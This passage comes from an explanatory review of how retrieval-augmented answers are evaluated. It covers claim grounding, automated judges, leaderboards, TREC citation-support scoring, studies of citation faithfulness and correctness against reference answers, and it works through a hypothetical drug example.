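The middle row follows from a formula. If each claim is grounded with probability g, independently of the others, then all n claims in an answer are grounded with probability gⁿ. For g = 0.95 and n = 10, that is about 0.60. Even with g = 0.99, nearly one in five answers with 20 claims would contain an unsupported claim.

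A perfect score on a small test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In the pilot by Irany and Akwafuo, all 200 claims from 25 answers passed. Even if the judge made no mistakes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5% per claim, at 95% confidence and assuming independent claims. At that rate, with eight claims per answer, roughly one answer in nine would contain an unsupported claim.

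Padding an answer with easy, grounded claims raises the share of its claims that are grounded. An answer with two unsupported claims out of four scores 50%, but adding six grounded claims would raise its score to 80% without fixing either error. Padding doesn't change the count of unsupported claims, though long answers have more chances to include one. A pass-or-fail score treats a slightly wrong date the same as an invented treatment. The score also depends on how the evaluator averages. If one answer makes a single unsupported claim and another makes 19 grounded ones, 95% of all claims are grounded, but the average of the two answers' scores is 50%.

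An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is supported. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries because two supported claims can together convey something the source does not contain, for example when events appear in the wrong order. Suppose a director resigned in January and a regulator fined the company in March. "The regulator fined the company. The director resigned" contains two grounded claims, but most readers would conclude that the fine came first. After checking the claims, the evaluator should read the whole answer once against the passages.

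### Which unsupported claims matter

Whether the passages contradict a claim is a separate question from how much harm the claim could do. With the drug Z passages, an answer that gave the observational study 4,300 participants rather than 4,200 would contradict the evidence but harm hardly anyone. An answer that gave a limit of 1,000 mg a day would also contradict it, and could injure someone. Among additions to the evidence, which vary just as much, the approval date is harmless, but telling patients that the drug is safe in pregnancy, which no passage mentions, could be dangerous.

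*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, all by different language models. Human annotators marked content the article did not support as "Benign" if general knowledge backed it up, "Unwanted" if it was contradictory or otherwise unsupported, and "Questionable" if they could not tell.

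In FaithBench, 396 of the 750 summaries were Unwanted, 67 Questionable and 84 Benign, when each is classed by the worst label that most annotators gave. The other 203 had no fault. These proportions are a poor guide to ordinary summaries, because FaithBench uses articles on which automatic checkers disagreed. The share of summaries counted as faulty also depends heavily on which labels are included. It is 53% with Unwanted alone and 73% with all three. Unwanted covers both contradictions of the source and additions to it, so an evaluator who wants to tell the two apart needs another label.

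### Entailment models and prompted judges

An entailment model is usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts labelled by people or larger models. The evaluator gives it a passage and a claim. The model returns either probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, or a single consistency score, and the evaluator applies a threshold to reach a verdict. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open has only 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so running it on every answer takes little compute.

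A prompted judge is an LLM given the same task through a prompt. Depending on the prompt, it gives a verdict either on each claim in a list or on the whole text.

Tamber and colleagues compared the two approaches on four collections of annotated summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares, the share of faulty summaries that a checker flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing would score 50%. For the two prompted judges, the last column shows the score from the better of two prompts.

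| Checker | Type | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Trained detector, 110 million parameters | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Trained detector, 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini-high | Prompted judge | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 73.0% | 77.4% |

None of the checkers is very accurate, though all are models from 2025 or earlier. On FaithBench alone, the best result was 68.8%, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high with a different prompt. Some of the checkers were at a disadvantage on FaithBench because their disagreements determined which articles it included.

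Splitting the summaries into claims did not help the three larger models. For the prompted judges, the instructions changed along with the unit being judged, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Evaluators still have reason to test both versions on their own data before paying for the more expensive one.

### FaithJudge

To check a new summary of an article, Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article. People have already marked the unsupported parts of these summaries, labeled each one, and identified the relevant places in the source. The judge uses these examples and the article to determine whether the new summary contains unsupported content. With nine annotated summaries per article and o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%.

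The judge flagged 322 of the 396 Unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 sound ones (87%). When asked to sort summaries into three groups, it recognised only 10 of the 84 Benign ones, so Tamber and colleagues use it only for a yes-or-no verdict. More examples helped it find faults but slightly increased false alarms.

FaithJudge also did better on question answering, which is closer to ordinary RAG use. The model o3-mini-high scored 85.4% when given annotated answers from the RAGTruth dataset as examples, compared with 81.6% with a standard prompt. But the method requires people to have annotated several answers from the same source material, so it suits a fixed benchmark and cannot check an answer to a question a user has just asked.

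Its errors also distort the rates it reports. On FaithBench, it flagged 81.3% of faulty summaries and 13.3% of sound ones. If it made errors at the same rates everywhere, a model with faults in 10% of its summaries would appear to have them in about 20% (0.813 × 10% + 0.133 × 90%), and a model with faults in 70% would appear to have them in about 61%. The distortion is probably smaller on ordinary text because FaithBench is unusually hard, but false alarms inflate low rates the most.

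### Leaderboard results

Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard based on summaries. In the version launched in November 2025, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) long. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge. A commercial version of HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The leaderboard leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate but reports how many articles each model summarised, since a model could improve its rate by declining the difficult ones.

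At launch, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. All of these models now have successors. Vectara does not explain why strong reasoning models did badly. It may be because they draw their own conclusions, which this prompt forbids.

These rates are percentages of summaries, not of claims. If every summary contained 20 claims, each with the same independent chance of being unsupported, a rate of 13.6% would mean about 0.7% of the claims were unsupported. The leaderboard also can't show whether a flagged summary contained one small error or several fabrications.

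FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, and Tamber and colleagues break down the results by task. The last column covers all 511 responses from each model.

| Model | FaithBench summaries | Other summaries | Question answering | Descriptions written from data | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | 25% | 9% | 1% | 4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% | 15% | 9% | 13% | 16.1% |
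| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% | 28.4% |

The task affects the rate at least as much as the model does. GPT-4o's rate is eight times as high on the FaithBench summaries as on question answering, so the overall figure mostly reflects the mix of tasks. The question-answering column is the most relevant for choosing a RAG model, though it is based on only 139 responses per model. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives a later selection of results, in which Gemini-2.5-Flash has the lowest overall rate, at 6.3%.

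The number of responses counted as faulty also depends on the judge. o3-mini-high flagged 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, and Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own. The rankings varied less, as all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last of three models and differed only over which of the other two came first.

Tamber and colleagues also compared the leaderboards with human annotations of ten models, counting all three labels as faults. FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard at the time, which used an earlier version of HHEM. If there were no ties, Kendall's tau was about 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the HHEM leaderboard. The HHEM leaderboard used a different and larger set of articles, which may account for some of the gap.

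### Scoring the drug Z answer

Put "According to the passages" in front of each sentence of the drug Z answer:

- (a) "Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults" fails. The observational study, P1, could not show that the drug was the cause. The trial, P2, found no significant difference, but that doesn't prove that the drug has no effect, so the claim is "not addressed" rather than "contradicted", in the sense that the passages stop short of it.
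- (b) "The highest daily dose of drug Z is 100 mg" passes on the strength of the leaflet, P3. The limit is out of date, but the ordinary test asks only what the passages contain.
- (c) "Drug Z is taken with food" passes, because the leaflet contains this direction. The answer cites P1 for it, which affects citation support but not grounding.
- (d) "Drug Z was approved in 2011" fails, because no passage mentions the approval.

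Two of the four claims (50%) are grounded, and the answer fails the pass-or-fail test. The two unsupported claims differ greatly in the harm they could do. The approval date is true and would count as Benign in FaithBench's terms, but a patient who believes the claim about strokes might take drug Z instead of a treatment that works.

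## Citations: whether the cited passage supports the sentence, and whether the model used it

The drug Z answer cites P1, the observational study, for the claim that the drug is taken with food. The claim is grounded in the leaflet, but a user who opens P1 will find nothing about food. Citations therefore need their own checks, and an evaluator can ask three separate questions about a sentence:

- Does any retrieved passage support it? This is grounding.
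- Does the passage it cites support it? This is citation support.
- Did the model use the cited passage to produce it? This is citation faithfulness.

A reader can determine grounding and citation support by comparing the answer with the passages, but this can't establish faithfulness, which is whether the model used the passage it cites. A model that remembered a limit of 100 mg and then picked a passage that agreed would give the same answer as one that took the limit from the passage, so testing faithfulness requires running the system again with altered passages to see whether the answer changes.

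### The TREC support scale

In TREC's RAG track, judges compare each sentence with a passage it cites and choose one of three labels. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give each label a weight:

- Full support (1): the passage supports everything in the sentence.
- Partial support (0.5): the passage supports some of the sentence but not the rest.
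- No support (0): the passage supports none of it.

Two scores follow from the weights:

weighted precision = sum of the weights / number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of the weights / number of sentences in the answer

A citation that doesn't support its sentence lowers both scores. A sentence without a citation lowers only recall. For the drug Z answer, the labels are:

| Sentence | Cited passage | Label | Weight |
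|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults | P1 | Partial: fewer strokes among older users, but no proof of the cause | 0.5 |
| (b) The highest daily dose is 100 mg | P3 | Full | 1 |
| (c) It is taken with food | P1 | None: the wrong passage | 0 |
| (d) It was approved in 2011 | None | None: no citation | 0 |

Precision is 1.5/3 = 0.50 and recall is 1.5/4 = 0.375. If (c) cited the leaflet instead, they would rise to 0.83 and 0.625. If the system deleted the citation from (c), precision would rise to 0.75 and recall would stay at 0.375, so scoring on precision alone rewards a system for citing less.

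The label for (a) is debatable. That sentence failed the "According to" test, yet here it gets half credit, the same as a sentence with one supported fact and one harmless addition. A judge who thinks "prevents" is the whole point of the sentence would choose "no support", and the scores would drop to 0.33 and 0.25.

Systems in the 2024 track could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the judges read only the first because the organisers couldn't afford to have people read them all. A system that cited one good passage followed by 19 irrelevant ones therefore lost no precision, even though precision is meant to discourage overcitation. A sentence that needed two passages together could be judged at most partially supported. Thakur and colleagues leave open how to score several citations for one sentence.

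### How often people and GPT-4o agree

Thakur and colleagues compared human assessors from NIST with GPT-4o on 45 submissions to the 2024 track. The submissions answered 36 questions. For 22 of them, the assessors labelled from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it.

| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
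| Same label from both | 56% | 72% |
| "No support" from the assessors | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" from GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Given how often each side used each label, the two would agree by chance on about 34% of pairs from scratch and 35% with editing. Kappa is therefore about 0.33 and 0.57, respectively.

The 72% may partly reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. An assessor who can't decide between "partial" and "no support" can simply accept "partial" if the screen already shows it. The two groups of questions did not overlap, so the 14 questions may also have been easier. To separate these explanations, assessors would have to label the same pairs with and without a label already shown. Until someone does that, 56% is the better estimate of how often people and GPT-4o agree when they label independently.

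To check whether the assessor or GPT-4o was wrong when they disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person label a sample of 537 such pairs from scratch. This independent judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor.

| | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally from scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
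| Originally with editing | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

All these kappas are low because Thakur and colleagues sampled only pairs that the assessor and GPT-4o had labelled differently, so the independent judge could match at most one of them on each pair. The figures show which grader a third person tends to side with in a dispute, and don't measure accuracy on ordinary pairs. The bottom row is more surprising, because the independent judge still preferred GPT-4o's labels even though the assessors had seen them and deliberately overruled them. But there was only one judge, who chose "full support" for half of the sample. Someone that lenient will tend to side with the more lenient grader, which was usually GPT-4o.

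Both the assessor and GPT-4o made mistakes. The assessor chose "no support" for a sentence that gave the ages of Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, although the cited passage confirms this. Another sentence claimed that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The cited passage doesn't mention this, but the assessor chose "full support", perhaps from memory. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, failed to distinguish police from security specialists, or gave "partial support" to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme.

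Using another model is a poor way to settle such disputes. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 405B reached a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs judged from scratch, but −0.20 with the assessors, so language models seem to judge in similar ways. GPT-4o was much better at ranking systems than you would expect from its 56%. Kendall's tau between its ranking and the human one was above 0.79 for both precision and recall.

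### Support scores at TREC 2025

The 2025 track kept the labels and formulas, but GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge. Upadhyay and colleagues report scores from both the model and human assessors for the same 17 questions. The table gives weighted precision for six of the systems.

| System | Human assessors | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 |
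| cru-ablR | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| gpt41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The model judge again gave higher scores, but the gap varied by system. Its score was 0.06 higher for gpt41 and 0.27 higher for hltcoe-gpt5.searcher, which reversed their order. Across all the systems, the two judges' rankings were close.

The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from nearly all in some systems to hardly any in others. Some systems left many sentences uncited. For example, grilllab-gpt45-gen had a precision of 0.51 but a recall of 0.31, which suggests that roughly two sentences in five had no citation.

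An answer can be well supported but not useful. The system with the best support score, no-llm-refined, had the lowest completeness score of the 20 systems whose completeness people checked. Its answers contained 6% of the vital nuggets, compared with 39% for the most complete system, Kun-Third. The name "no-llm-refined" suggests that the system copies sentences instead of writing them, and Rashkin and colleagues found that a passage almost always supports a sentence copied from it.

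### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

Unlike the research systems entered in TREC, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above some search results, reach more than two billion people by Google's count. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. They downloaded the cited pages, then had Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page that the overview cited.

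| Finding | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| The pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No page addresses it | 7.0% |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

Xu and colleagues count the last three rows as unsupported, which gives a rate of 11.0%. If one supporting source were enough to ground a claim, claims with conflicting sources would count as grounded and the rate would fall to 9.6%. If all "vague" claims also counted as unsupported, the rate would rise to 15.4%. Some of these claims have thin support. For example, one overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the sources gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony.

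This check is more lenient than TREC's, since a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even one that Google attached to a different sentence. It can also be too harsh, because the researchers did not download posts from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. More than half of the claims that looked contradicted or unaddressed came from overviews that cited at least one such post. If those posts supported every such claim, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check, because Google seems to take temperatures from a live feed and the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them. Fewer than half of the claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health.

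Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each finding, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support for the claim. The checkers compared each claim only with the pages the model had matched to it, so they could have missed support on other pages. The claim extractor rarely added claims that weren't in the text, but it left out about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, and nobody knows how well supported those facts were.

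The unsupported claims were concentrated in some of the overviews. No unsupported claims appeared in 42% of overviews, while 3% had support for fewer than half of their claims. If every overview made 13 claims, roughly the average, and each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only about 22% of overviews would have no unsupported claims. The level of support also depends on the searches. Half of these searches were about sport. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AI company Oumi found that cited sources supported only 67% of the claims in AI Overviews.

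### Citations attached afterwards

The checks so far compare a sentence with a text, whereas *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines how the model came to cite that text. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two passages, one stating that Berlin is the capital and another that only praises Berlin's nightlife. The model may write "Berlin" from its training and then look for a passage containing that word, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. It might cite the passage about the capital, which supports the answer but played no part in producing it, or the one about nightlife, which doesn't support the answer at all.

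Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the cited passage is among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. No single test can establish the causal effect, but researchers can test some of its implications. For example, adding irrelevant text to the context should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained for RAG, with questions that people had typed into Google:

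1. The model answered each question from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The phrase that the researchers had pasted into a passage reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. Among those answers, the model cited the passage containing the phrase 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

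Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is easy to misread because it measures how often the model cited passages that had a phrase pasted in to attract a citation. It shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not how often this happens in ordinary answers. The experiment also had no control to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the pasted phrase.

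### The experiment with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control in a smaller version of the experiment. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They pasted four consecutive words from a sentence into another passage and measured

effect = P(cites the passage | words pasted in) − P(cites the passage | words left out)

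In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

The control rate depends on the type of passage. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, removing the pasted words restores the original context exactly, so the model repeats its first answer and the control rate is zero. For random passages, the control rate was 17 in 7,625. For a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, counting any citation of the passage can be misleading, because the model cited it 79–90% of the time after the pasting but 100% of the time in the control. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the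 sentence in question, the effect was 11–20 percentage points.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model. Reinforcement learning had rewarded these agents for correct final answers, which might also have improved their citations. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a retrieved passage it had not cited before.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
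|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The original model's rate is about one in seven on two of the Wikipedia-based sets, one in eleven on the third, and much lower on web text. Training on correct answers did not detectably improve it. The only statistically significant change was that R-Search got worse on web text. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more, but could have missed a smaller one. Khan and Bhuyan had switched off the agents' own searching, so the agents might behave differently in normal use. Still, the result makes sense, since no part of the reward depended on citing the right passage.

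These rates are far below 57%. The control can't explain the gap, because it subtracts nothing for this type of passage. The difference more likely comes from the model and the format. Khan and Bhuyan's models could give only one citation per sentence, so a model that followed the pasted words had to drop the right passage. In Wallat and colleagues' examples, a phrase can have several citations, so a model can add a doubtful one and still cite the right passage.

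Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. The model's instructions were to answer from the passages, and the altered passage contains some of the answer's words, so the model might have cited it in a poor attempt to follow those instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. Even if it never does, a change in citation shows only how the model chose the citation, not where it got the answer. The model might have learned who played the Joker from the article about Ledger and then picked the citation by matching words.

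### Changing a fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where a model's answer came from. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model reported the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had relied on its parametric knowledge. For drug Z, an evaluator could change "100 mg" to "60 mg" in the leaflet and see which limit the new answer gives.

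At first, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test then wrongly counted its answer as coming from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

After the correction, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest, at 13.3%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, about twice that of a Qwen model of similar size. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in telling whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

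The rates also depend on how far the new number is from the original. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the researchers moved a date by two to five years, 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. If a model processes the passage but discards an absurd date, it will repeat the original, and the test will wrongly count the answer as memory. Some models detect the change. About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both the false number and the right one and objected to the source.

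Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. A model that can produce a fact from memory may therefore still take its answer from the passage. However, the test only shows which source the model uses when the two conflict. In ordinary use they mostly agree, and then it may not be possible to attribute the answer to just one of them.

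Abbas and colleagues also ran entailment models on the same claims, but these could not distinguish claims made from memory from those based on the passages. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds no mismatch. That is right for ordinary passages, but it can't fully explain this experiment, because the cited passages now contained a different number. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory gave a number that appeared in the cited passage. A competent support check should have rejected all 35, so the entailment models were evidently weak as well.

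### Whether a reader should care

If the cited passage supports the sentence, a reader may lose nothing when the model chose the passage after writing the sentence. A user who opens the cited leaflet and finds a limit of 100 mg has the same reason to believe it either way. Similarly, a doctor who knows a dose by heart may still look up a reference before writing it down. Abbas and colleagues object that a passage which did not produce the claim cannot confirm it. This seems too strong, because the leaflet's value depends on who wrote it and when, not on how the model found it.

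A better objection is that if a model settles on "drug Z prevents strokes" before looking for support, it will find the observational study and pass over the trial that found no significant difference, and the reader won't learn of the trial from the citation. But a model that read both could also leave one out. In either case, an evaluator can catch the omission by comparing the answer with all the retrieved passages, without knowing how the model chose the citation.

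How a model chose its citations matters more to people who don't open them. Many readers will take a citation as a sign that the system looked something up, but it is a poor sign if answers from memory have citations just as often. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, even people who read the source may struggle to judge whether it supports the statement.

Whether the model used the cited passage matters most to whoever runs the system. A hospital that updates its leaflets expects the answers to change with them. A model that relies on its memory will keep giving 100 mg after the leaflet changes to 75 mg, and cite the leaflet for it. Checking whether the leaflet supports the answer can catch that error only after the leaflet has changed, but changing the number in a test copy can reveal the problem beforehand.

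## Factual correctness, and why it differs from grounding

When the regulator cut the maximum dose of drug Z to 75 mg a day, the 2020 leaflet, which gives the limit as 100 mg, stayed in the system's collection. The retrieved evidence therefore fully supports an answer of 100 mg, but that answer is wrong. A factually correct answer must give the limit in force on the day the user asks.

An evaluator can't settle whether an answer is factually correct from the retrieved passages. They need another source to check it against, such as a prepared answer, an expert or a new search, and any of these can be wrong too.

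### The four combinations

The drug Z answer contains one example of each combination:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | (c) Drug Z is taken with food | (b) The highest daily dose is 100 mg |
| Not grounded | (d) Drug Z was approved in 2011 | (a) Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults |

Half of the claims are grounded and half are true, so the answer scores 50% on both criteria. But the two verdicts agree only on (a) and (c), which is no better than chance (kappa is 0). Someone who saw only the scores might assume that the same claims passed both checks.

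The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a Google AI Overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987. It opened in 1986, but one of the cited pages, on Wikipedia, gave both years. If one supporting source is enough, the claim was grounded but false. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, yet it linked to a list of members that includes him. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) counts answers that misinterpret a source as "grounded but incorrect". By the "According to" test, however, a passage doesn't support a misreading of it, so the claim about Ma was both ungrounded and false.

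An answer can also be right on one point and wrong on another. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date. A grader who checked only the age would have marked the overview correct.

### Checking against a reference answer

The easiest way to check correctness is to compare the system's answer with a reference answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with reference answers. A language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Short questions make correctness much easier to measure, but the paper leaves open whether a model that improves on them also makes fewer errors in long answers.

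Reference answers can be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google cleaned the SimpleQA question set. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, the team had 1,218 questions. They then dropped 101 that were ambiguous or whose sources pointed to different answers, and 44 numerical ones whose sources did not agree with the reference answer to within 5%. Together, these made up 12% of the 1,218 questions. The rate for the whole of SimpleQA may be lower, because the team had deliberately kept questions that leading models failed, and a good model will be marked wrong on any question whose reference answer is wrong.

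They also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts as correct for Lilongwe. Together, these repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, with no change to the model.

Other reference answers were correct when written but are now out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks with answers from a new web search. Between 24% and 64% no longer matched. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17–24% of these questions.

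The 64% mismatch is hard to believe because BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so even random answers would match about half the time. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the comparison itself. But the problem is real, and it could hide the error in the drug Z answer. A reference answer prepared in 2020 would give 100 mg, so sentence (b) would pass on both grounding and correctness.

Many questions also have several good answers. In their study of Canadian case law, Zhao and colleagues measured "accuracy" as the share of claims in a system's answer that also followed from the expert's answer. Accuracy was 58–63% when the system worked from the expert's own documents and 42–49% when it had to find documents itself. Grounding fell much less, from 75–80% to 71–77%. But different judgments can support equally sound legal answers, and this measure counts a true claim as an error if it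 comes from a judgment the expert did not use. Zhao and colleagues therefore note that their "accuracy" is not an independent measure of legal correctness.

Some scores called "correctness" barely measure truth. The score in *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) combines how much of the necessary content an answer covers with how much of the answer relates to the question, so a false addition on the right topic may not lower the score. *RAGentA* (2025) uses a similar score to evaluate a system in which several models work together. The system improved on ordinary RAG by 10.7% in grounding but only 1.1% in "correctness". Because the score barely measures truth, the small gain doesn't rule out that the better-grounded answers were also truer.

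### Asking experts

Experts can recognise a correct answer that nobody prepared in advance, and can judge details that a short reference answer leaves out, but they are slow. Zhao and colleagues hired law students and a paralegal, who took two to three hours to write answers to eight questions. The researchers still had to remove about 30 examples with obvious errors. Judging retrieved documents took more than an hour per question, although the researchers had expected it to be quicker than writing answers. Data collection and manual evaluation together cost about 6,000 Canadian dollars.

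An expert's memory can also be out of date. A doctor who last prescribed drug Z in 2023 might accept the 100 mg limit as correct without looking it up, so physicians who rate medical answers need access to current sources.

### Searching again

An evaluator can instead have a model search for new evidence on each claim. This works for questions without a reference answer and can catch outdated facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), turning on search made models 27–42 percentage points more accurate at checking claims. But a checker that searches is itself a RAG system and can fail in the same ways. In that study, models that read only the snippets on the results page gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% when they opened a page.

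Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated search errors from judgment errors in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They tested a checker built on a small open model on 293 claims. It first searched small collections containing only evidence that people had already marked as relevant, and one search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When it searched the full collections (about 20 million passages for Wikipedia), its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting it search repeatedly didn't recover the loss.

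Finding the evidence did not guarantee a right verdict either. With the small collections, the checker wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide 15 of those 33. It decided the other 18, but the program's safety rules overturned its verdicts. One of these 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

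In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), carefully selected evidence raised language models' average macro-F1 by 233%, while web search helped some models and hardly helped others. But someone has to select that evidence, which brings back much of the cost of using experts.

A new search may also return the source of the original mistake. The Miami Herald article describes how Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a page claiming he had won an invented hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating. A checker that searched the web for confirmation could easily have found the same page.

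### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi to measure how accurate AI Overviews are. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains the method:

1. A program entered SimpleQA questions into Google and saved each overview.
2. It collected the text fragments that the overview's links pointed to.
3. GPT-5 compared the overview with the reference answer and judged only the fact that the question asked for.
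4. HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, checked every claim in the overview against the fragments.

Reported accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, to 91% in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did, and the share of correct answers without full support from their links rose from 37% to 56%. Press reports describe an analysis of 4,326 searches, which is the number of questions in SimpleQA, but according to Webb's own figures, Oumi could assess only 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. The rise from 37% to 56% is based on just 158 questions, for which Oumi had usable overviews from both Gemini versions.

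| Share of all overviews | Gemini 2, 158 questions | Gemini 3, same 158 | Gemini 3, all 1,609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% | 9% |

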